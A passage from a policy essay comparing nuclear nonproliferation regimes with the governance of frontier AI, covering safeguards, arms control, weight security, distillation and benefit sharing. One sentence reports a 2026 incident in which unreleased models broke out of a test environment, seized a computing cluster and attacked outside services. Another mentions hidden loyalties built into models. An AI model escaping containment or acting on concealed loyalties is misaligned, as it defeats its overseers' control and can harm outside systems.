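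|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The answer depends on whether a half-built reactor counts, because counting it adds three weapons programme starts, enough to reverse the result. Miller then ran nine models adjusting for factors such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of starting a weapons programme in seven of them, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. He acknowledges that with so few cases his tests could miss a real effect, but thinks this is less worrying because most of the estimates are small and negative.

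Miller argues that a reactor creates political obstacles to building a bomb, even if it makes the task technically easier. A state with an energy programme buys from foreign firms, employs identifiable scientists and usually has inspectors on site, so other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. The state also has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on imported fuel. Since 1978 the United States has exported nuclear technology only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the other major suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

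Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for training and research reactors. More than 20 of the states in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Miller counts only power reactors that a state was building or running. Knowledge may make a weapons programme more tempting, while dependence on a foreign supplier makes it riskier. If so, suppliers would do better to share technology that requires continuing supply than technology that a recipient can learn from and keep.

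None of these numbers is strong evidence on its own. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested the variables in this literature and found that most did not strongly explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and even fewer helped predict it.

### How India used a gift to build a bomb

India is the clearest case of a state turning civilian help into a nuclear explosive. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, known as CIRUS, and in February 1956 the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. The reactor's design was ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium.

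India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. India separated the plutonium at its own reprocessing plant and exploded a device in May 1974. It called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive", which let it maintain that it had kept its promise. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty.

India conducted the test eighteen years after receiving the heavy water. A supplier judging the deal after ten years would have thought it a success. By the time Canada ended its nuclear cooperation in 1976, India had the reactor, the plutonium and the trained scientists, and Canada could take none of them back. Fuhrmann makes the same point about Iraq, whose scientists kept their knowledge after Israel destroyed a French-supplied reactor in 1981.

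The test frightened suppliers into tightening the rules. They drew up a list of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The CIA named ten states that might follow India. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons.

### What inspectors caught and missed

Iraq was an NPT member in good standing when it tried to build a bomb. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration by counting and measuring the material. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's main research centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order. At the same time, Iraq was enriching uranium in buildings and at sites it had not declared. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991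 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. Those inspectors then destroyed the programme.

The inspectors had done what the agreement required of them, so the IAEA's members approved broader requirements, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture of key equipment, and must admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, because enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic traces that are hard to clean away. But the protocol is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has an obvious reason not to accept it. Robichaud counted 140 states with a protocol in force in 2023.

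In North Korea, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in small samples of dust. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the dust. Plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so they could use the proportion of americium to estimate when the plutonium had been separated. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, and therefore to more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

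The inspectors could not tell how much was missing, so they asked to examine two waste sites that might have helped them find out. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

The United States then made a deal with North Korea, the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors watch the idle plants, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The freeze lasted eight years. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, a second route to the bomb. The deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and it tested a weapon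 in October 2006.

The Agreed Framework did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but it held back plutonium production for most of a decade. It covered only the route to a bomb that inspectors knew about, and the largest project promised to North Korea in return was still unfinished when the deal broke down.

Iran's agreement, by contrast, broke down while inspectors were confirming compliance. Iran had built enrichment plants in secret, and US intelligence later concluded that it had run a nuclear weapons programme until 2003. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, it agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (weapons-grade is about 90%) and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one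 bomb (its breakout time) from a few months to about a year. Inspectors gained access to the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 the United States left the deal anyway and restored its sanctions. President Trump objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or regional policy. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60% and had cut back the inspectors' access. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that September, and the deal is now defunct.

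The 2015 agreement had the strictest monitoring of the three cases, yet one party withdrew in less than three years. Monitoring could not stop a leading state from deciding that it no longer liked the terms. Iran also lost its safeguarded sites to air strikes. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the nuclear programmes that states had attacked earlier were also under IAEA safeguards. A lagging state considering inspection today has reason to fear that the sites it opens to inspectors could still be attacked.

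### Why restraining outsiders is easier

The NPT restricts states that already have the bomb much less than it restricts others. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the treaty was possible only because of this difference, since great powers gain from a rule that preserves their advantage. They can also tolerate some cheating, because the tenth state to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first. States can do much of the monitoring by tracking goods across borders, which is less intrusive than examining what a rival does at home.

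They expect three sources of trouble. First, states outside the club will resent the economic cost and need compensation. Second, firms and governments inside it will want to sell to them, especially when the danger seems to have passed. When the Cold War ended, for example, the Western states replaced their strict committee on technology exports to the communist bloc with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Third, great powers will overlook violations by their friends. For AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the club could give other states access to hosted models, much as the IAEA extends the benefits of nuclear energy. This could help keep those states from building their own frontier models, but it would not slow the race inside the club.

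### Treaties between equals

The United States and the Soviet Union did restrain each other through treaties, and from the late 1980s they used inspectors to check compliance. Their treaties of the 1970s had relied mainly on satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total, while each other's inspectors watched. Each also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

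The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range forces to 6,000 warheads a side, by the treaty's counting rules. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspector learned how many there were without seeing their design.

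Neither treaty is still in force. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 after the one extension its terms allowed. China never joined either agreement.

Even at their best, the treaties limited an arms race that was mostly over. Robichaud notes that the two sides still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the timing by diminishing returns. Once each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, another thousand warheads added so little that either side could give them up without losing much.

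Biological weapons show what can happen without inspection. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. It has no verification provisions because the signatories did not believe verification was possible. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Defectors had described the programme to Western intelligence by the time President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

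Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states signed the Biological Weapons Convention because they had little need for the weapons. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. That may explain why the United States gave them up, but it doesn't fit the Soviet Union, which had plenty of hydrogen bombs and still thought biological weapons worth a huge secret programme. If one state sees little value in a technology, that is only weak assurance that its rival won't pursue it.

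### Have great powers ever given up a technology they needed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. In their account of the most likely exceptions, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when few people thought such weapons useful, and compliance was easy to check because space is transparent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have worked well, and the United States withdrew once such defences looked more promising.

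The ABM Treaty is a better counterexample than they allow. They treat it as a limit on deployment, but it also banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It lasted 30 years, and for much of that time American leaders thought space-based defences worth pursuing. President Reagan wanted them enough to let the 1986 Reykjavik summit fail over them, even though he and Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed abolishing nuclear weapons there. The United States nevertheless stayed in the treaty until 2002. But nobody had shown that such defences would work, so the case does not show a great power giving up a technology of proven value.

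Two other treaties with inspections test the claim. The INF Treaty banned a class of effective missiles, including their production and flight-testing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Under international inspection, Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States did so in 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves list this convention as a precedent for international verification. But both sides in the INF Treaty could reach the same targets with missiles launched from submarines, aircraft or more distant silos, and no great power depended on poison gas.

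Nuclear testing comes closer. The Soviet Union carried out its last announced test explosion in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and all three then went more than 25 years without another. This held back the development of new designs for their most powerful weapons, even though the treaty banning all tests never entered into force. Computer simulation and smaller experiments were again a partial substitute, since they let the three states maintain the weapons they had already tested.

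The claim therefore survives, but it covers few cases, because very few technologies are both militarily decisive and without a substitute. Nuclear weapons may be the only clear example since 1945. The one serious attempt to stop the nuclear race near its start was the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, later its foreign minister, wrote that Stalin would never have given it up. A single failure between two new rivals, one of which had already used the weapon, is weak evidence for a general law.

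The nuclear record is still a warning for any agreement between the United States and China. The successful cases of restraint involved technologies with substitutes, doubtful military value or diminishing returns, and advanced AI may have none of these. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave open whether it will have any of them. If developers learn to make one class of systems safe, and more powerful systems add only a little, the leading states may come to see little value in racing further, just as the nuclear powers came to see little value in another thousand warheads. If each advance stays as valuable as the last, the START treaties are a poor guide to what the leading AI states would accept.

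## Why copied weights cannot be counted like fissile material

The IAEA's safeguards rely on the fact that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which inspectors can measure. A model's weights are a file, which a state can copy in minutes without using anything up.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA divides a nuclear plant into zones, and the operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. About once a year the operator also measures everything in the zone, and inspectors check the result. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the equation that compares the records with the measurements:

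material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records, and the closing stock is the amount the operator finds. If the material comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. If it is a powder or a liquid, a small difference is normal because of measurement error.

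A shortfall becomes alarming when it approaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Inspectors also have a limited time to find the shortfall. The detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary roughly match the time a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

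| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

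Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 220 kilograms left, according to its records. But someone has secretly removed nine, so the operator finds only 211. The missing nine kilograms exceed a significant quantity. Measurement error is an unlikely explanation, because the 2022 glossary gives an expected standard error of about 0.5% for this type of plant, or 1.5 kilograms on the 300 received. To hide the loss, the operator would have to falsify records, replace the missing items with dummies or borrow material from another plant during the inspection.

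The method is weaker at large plants. The expected error is 1% at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 4,000 kilograms of plutonium between two inventories, the error would be 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, and a thief could take enough for a bomb without causing a suspicious shortfall. The 2001 glossary's standards include a 90% chance of detection at the high level and a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. A plant relying on accounting alone could meet both standards for a loss of 8 kilograms only if it handled no more than about 270 kilograms between inventories. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras.

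### A copy leaves no shortfall

The accounting used for plutonium would not detect the copying of a model's weights. If a data centre starts the year with one file of weights, records no additions or removals, and ends the year with one file, its accounts balance. They would balance even if someone had copied the file a thousand times, because the original would still be there and the copies would be somewhere else.

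Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 billion bits per second can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, would take about 37 minutes at one byte per weight. Developers can halve these times by storing each weight in half a byte, as Moonshot did with an earlier model. The IAEA aimed to find missing plutonium within a month, and in that time the same line could carry more than 3,000 copies of the trillion-weight model.

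Copied weights are ready to run as soon as they are on suitable chips, whereas a state needs weeks to turn plutonium into bomb parts. Defining a significant quantity of weights would also make little sense, because one complete copy is enough to make any number of others.

A state cannot convincingly show that it has given up a model's weights. After South Africa dismantled its warheads, IAEA inspectors could compare its stock of enriched uranium with the records of the plant that had made it. A government that promised to delete a model could wipe its disks in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. An agreement that depends on a state no longer having a particular model is therefore almost impossible to verify.

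### Theft and open release

AI capability can spread without any chips changing hands. A thief can copy weights over a network or onto a portable drive, and the owner may never find out, because the originals stay in place. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that US defence and intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on guidelines for securing weights and test them in a government facility. This suggests that the industry does not yet have a standard the government trusts.

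IFP also describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. This was not a theft of weights, but if a leading company could not stop its own models from taking over a cluster, a foreign intelligence service might also be able to break into one.

Developers can also give their weights away. At first, Chinese companies benefited from American models. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* recounts that 01.AI, an eight-month-old Chinese start-up, topped a ranking of open models in November 2023 with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA. Its founder said the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. By 2026, American companies were building on Chinese models. Chan told Congress that Airbnb's customer service software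 relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Open release can spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. The British and American testing institutes asked Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone gave it initial access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

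A company that sells hosted access can fix a weakness like this or cut off a dangerous customer. Moonshot can stop offering Kimi K3 for download, but it cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

Chip controls may even encourage open release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thinks Beijing allows open release mainly because it underestimates the risks. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, he guesses that about a quarter of the explanation lies in other causes, including a shortage of chips to serve customers directly. OpenAI competes with the Chinese labs, which may color his view. But the incentive is plausible, since a company that cannot serve many customers gives up less revenue by letting them run the model themselves.

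### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, does not copy the weights. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

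The data needed to distil a model can be much smaller than a file of its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into others. At about four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes, less than a sixtieth of the size of the trillion-weight model. The data also leaves the owner's computers as ordinary answers to customers.

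On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six extracted billions of tokens and that distillation is the core of their strategy. According to the agencies, the companies hid behind networks of intermediaries to get round American firms' regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

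China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, but said it was willing to talk.

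The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its use on this scale against restricted models, through disguised accounts and in breach of the owners' terms. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. According to NDTV, they made no concrete commitments. These positions leave some room for a rule on how companies access each other's models, though the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as theft.

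The concern is military as well as commercial. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds that some Chinese researchers, many linked to the armed forces or the defence industry, have studied how to distil models without being noticed.

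### How much of the narrowing gap it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's analysis comes closest to measuring the effect of distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar results with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If "several" means four, distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold. It could then be the largest single factor in closing the gap, but the developer would still have to make up the rest in other ways.

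The evidence for this estimate is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The savings vary greatly between tests and shrink when the distilled model is very small. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

China would lose less than distillation now contributes if its companies could replace it with other methods. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the loss would be modest. Developers mostly use distilled answers to give a model a starting point, and the largest gains come later in post-training, when the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without this starting data, though the process was less efficient. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American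 companies do, but they distil because it is cheaper.

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also sees distillation as only part of the explanation and attributes many of the gains to the model's size. He notes that a preliminary estimate puts Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is evidence against a sudden leap caused by Claude Fable 5's answers, but distillation could still have contributed steadily, because a steady contribution would already be part of the trend.

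Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be another clue that it was distilled. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The public versions of those models have safeguards against such requests, so a company distilling them would presumably get few good examples. But this does not apply to every Chinese model. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

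Distillation has most likely shortened the American lead substantially without creating China's ability to compete. It is also better suited to following than to overtaking. But a company that catches up cheaply can spend the savings on its own research, so the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went too far when he said that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". American companies could prevent rivals from distilling their best models by keeping those models to themselves, but they would forgo the revenue from selling access.

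### Where weights are less different than they seem

A stolen file is of little use without chips. Each Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. A state that wants help with one cyberattack or one weapons problem could easily get that many. Running hundreds of thousands of software agents would take many thousands of chips. Chips therefore limit how much a state can do with a stolen model much more than they limit who can use it.

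Weights also lose value over time. Plutonium stolen in 1970 could still go into a bomb today, but within six to 12 months a model stolen from the leader may be no better than one anyone can download. An old model is worth little to a state trying to win a race. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, so ageing does less to reduce the danger from small groups.

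Nuclear knowledge, like model weights, can be copied while the owner keeps the original, so it could never be counted either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The recipients still had to build plants and produce the material, which took years and gave others a chance to notice. A state that obtains a model's weights may not face that delay, because it may already have suitable chips in an ordinary data centre.

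Owners can make theft harder. They can encrypt the weights in storage and decrypt them only inside chips with protected memory, so that a stolen file is unreadable without the key. Because the file is large, they can also slow theft by limiting how fast the servers send out data. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model takes about three months to send, yet the same connection can carry about 30,000 tokens of text per second to customers. A thief with physical access could still copy the disks.

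These measures protect a model's owner from thieves, whereas IAEA safeguards are designed to detect cheating by the owner. A government that holds the keys to a model can copy it at any time, and a rival has no way to check that it hasn't. Encryption also doesn't prevent distillation, because customers have to be able to read the model's answers.

### Is the nuclear analogy wrong?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is too different from nuclear technology for an agency modelled on the IAEA to work. They call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Members can control plutonium and enriched uranium in this way, but not software that anyone can copy. They also point out that AI has far more civilian uses, and that its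 strategic value usually rises gradually as models improve, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Supporters of controls on compute reply that governments can track chips the way they track plutonium. Nobody can send a chip over a network or copy it like a file. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

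Horowitz and Kahn reject this reply. They argue that smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China and that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms will get more from each chip, and if open models are good enough for most military purposes, few states will need a large stock of the best hardware.

Their prediction about Chinese chips looks right so far, but the change may take years. Chan told Congress that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000. He also said China's chipmakers still could not buy ASML's most advanced machines, and that a Chinese prototype was probably years from commercial use. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. If the most dangerous stage of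 the race comes before then, a temporary bottleneck would still be useful.

The argument also conflates the scarcity of chips with inspectors' ability to count them. An export cartel needs chips to be scarce because it works by denying them to outsiders, while verification requires only that the parties can find and count them. The IAEA can account for uranium even though many states can enrich their own. Likewise, China could make all its own chips and declare them to the United States, if inspectors could find any it left out. Horowitz and Kahn's case is therefore stronger against keeping AI from third states than against a deal in which the two leading states limit themselves.

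The point about gradual value is harder to answer. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium was 8 kilograms in both its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, because the physics of a bomb had not changed. A limit on AI chips would have no such fixed basis. As developers learn to do more with each chip, the number of undeclared chips that the parties could safely tolerate would fall, and they would have to keep renegotiating the limit.

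## What could be shared with a rival, and what it gives away

A leading state that wants to offer a rival something in exchange for restraint has to choose what to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the options into resources such as chips and training methods, access to finished AI systems, and money. Advocates of sharing want to speed up growth in poorer countries, let those countries develop AI on their own terms, or serve the aims of leading states, which can include easing a race. The study also describes how sharing can fail or do harm. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, or the parties' interests may be too far apart. Rivalry limits what leading states will share, sharing can give more actors dangerous capabilities, and a state can use what it shares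 to put pressure on the recipient.

Dennis and colleagues mainly have poorer countries in mind. Sending chips to a country without a frontier developer hardly affects the race, but sending the same chips to China might save its developers months. Before offering its main rival a deal, a leading state has to consider what it could take back if the deal failed and how much faster the rival could then race.

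### Money and hosted access

Money is the easiest thing to stop sharing. Dennis and colleagues mention cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. Money helps a recipient race only if someone will sell it the chips and expertise it needs, and export controls keep China from buying the best chips. The leader can't recover past payments but can refuse to make the next one, which is why cash deals can collapse in Stafford and Trager's game. A block of shares would be a firmer commitment, because the leader would have to confiscate property to cancel it.

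Hosted access lets the recipient use a strong model for medicine, engineering or public services, and the owner can end it within minutes. Many third states would gain little from hosted access alone, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries, as Dennis and colleagues point out. People there may need computers and reliable internet more.

China would gain more, since American companies try to keep Chinese customers out. Its developers could use the model to write code and analyse experiments, and they could train their own models on its outputs. The owner could block such requests, but the offer would then be worth less to Beijing. A rival also has reasons to distrust hosted access, because the developer can build hidden loyalties into the model and the host can switch it off in a crisis.

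### Chips and computing time

A leader can rent out computing time on chips that stay in its own data centres. It can cut off access at once, though the recipient keeps any weights it has already trained and downloaded. Chips shipped abroad are much harder to recover. Renting out or shipping chips would directly help China race, because its developers are short of them.

Chips go out of date, so a recipient that depends on imports needs a new supply every few years. This gives the supplier the kind of leverage Miller described with imported reactor fuel, though it will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. A supplier could keep more control by selling chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message. But few governments would build an economy on chips that a rival could switch off, unless they could do the same to the rival's chips.

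### Safety methods and research results

A leading state cannot take back a method once it has explained it to a rival. It may not want to take back a safety method, because an accident in one country can harm both. But safety research can also improve capability. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

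Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge areas of research by the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable. For example, two states would both need to trust a device for checking each other's data centres, and they could develop it together without revealing how they train their models.

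Testing methods are riskier to share, because a good method for making a model misbehave can also be used to attack it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make models misbehave, with clear limits on what each side reveals.

These exchanges are easy to start but produce little restraint. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a framework of "parallel" action, an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would describe the risks it sees and how it deals with them, and neither would make its own testing or restraint depend on a concession from the other. This removes the need for a negotiation, but it also means the leader gets no restraint in return for what it shares, since the laggard would receive the same information if it kept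 racing.

Other research results are worth more to a laggard than safety tests are, because a better training method helps it build its next model, while a safety test mostly helps it examine the one it has. The leader can't take back a result once it has shared it, but it can choose when to share it. If it shares every result nine months after producing it, a laggard that does no research of its own will always be nine months behind, however quickly the leader advances. Stafford and Trager suggested a scheduled handover like this, but the laggard can't be sure it has received everything.

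### Weights and joint projects

A state that receives model weights has a finished system immediately. The recipient can run the model privately, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and the leader cannot take the copies back. The weights do not reveal how to build a better model, but a strong model can help the recipient do that research. A third state would prefer weights to hosted access mainly because it would not have to depend on the leader. For China, only weights clearly better than those of its own models would be a significant inducement.

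A joint project would share almost everything. A Lawfare article proposes a US–Chinese laboratory called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into the lab, which would adapt one base model into two versions, each fitted to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute roughly equally, which alone would be a large transfer to China because the United States has far more chips.

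While the project lasted, each side would see much of what the other was doing. If it broke up, each would leave with the base model and researchers who knew how to build the next one, so the side that had been behind could then race from an equal position. Either side could also use what it had learned in a second, secret project.

### Rival offers to third states

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies form a group whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise miss out, and act together to keep non-members from undercutting these commitments. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA. As in the nuclear case, offering benefits in return for commitments could restrain states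 that do not yet have the technology. It offers less to China, which already builds frontier models and would gain mainly by joining the group that sets the rules.

Others propose sharing technology mainly within an alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a proposal for democracies to cooperate on infrastructure, supply chains and safety research so that they can jointly dominate the AI industry. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials similarly want to spread American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. This kind of sharing is a way to compete with the rival and might speed up the race.

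China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). It has 29 founding members and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the members, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. WAICO will operate outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing ceremony.

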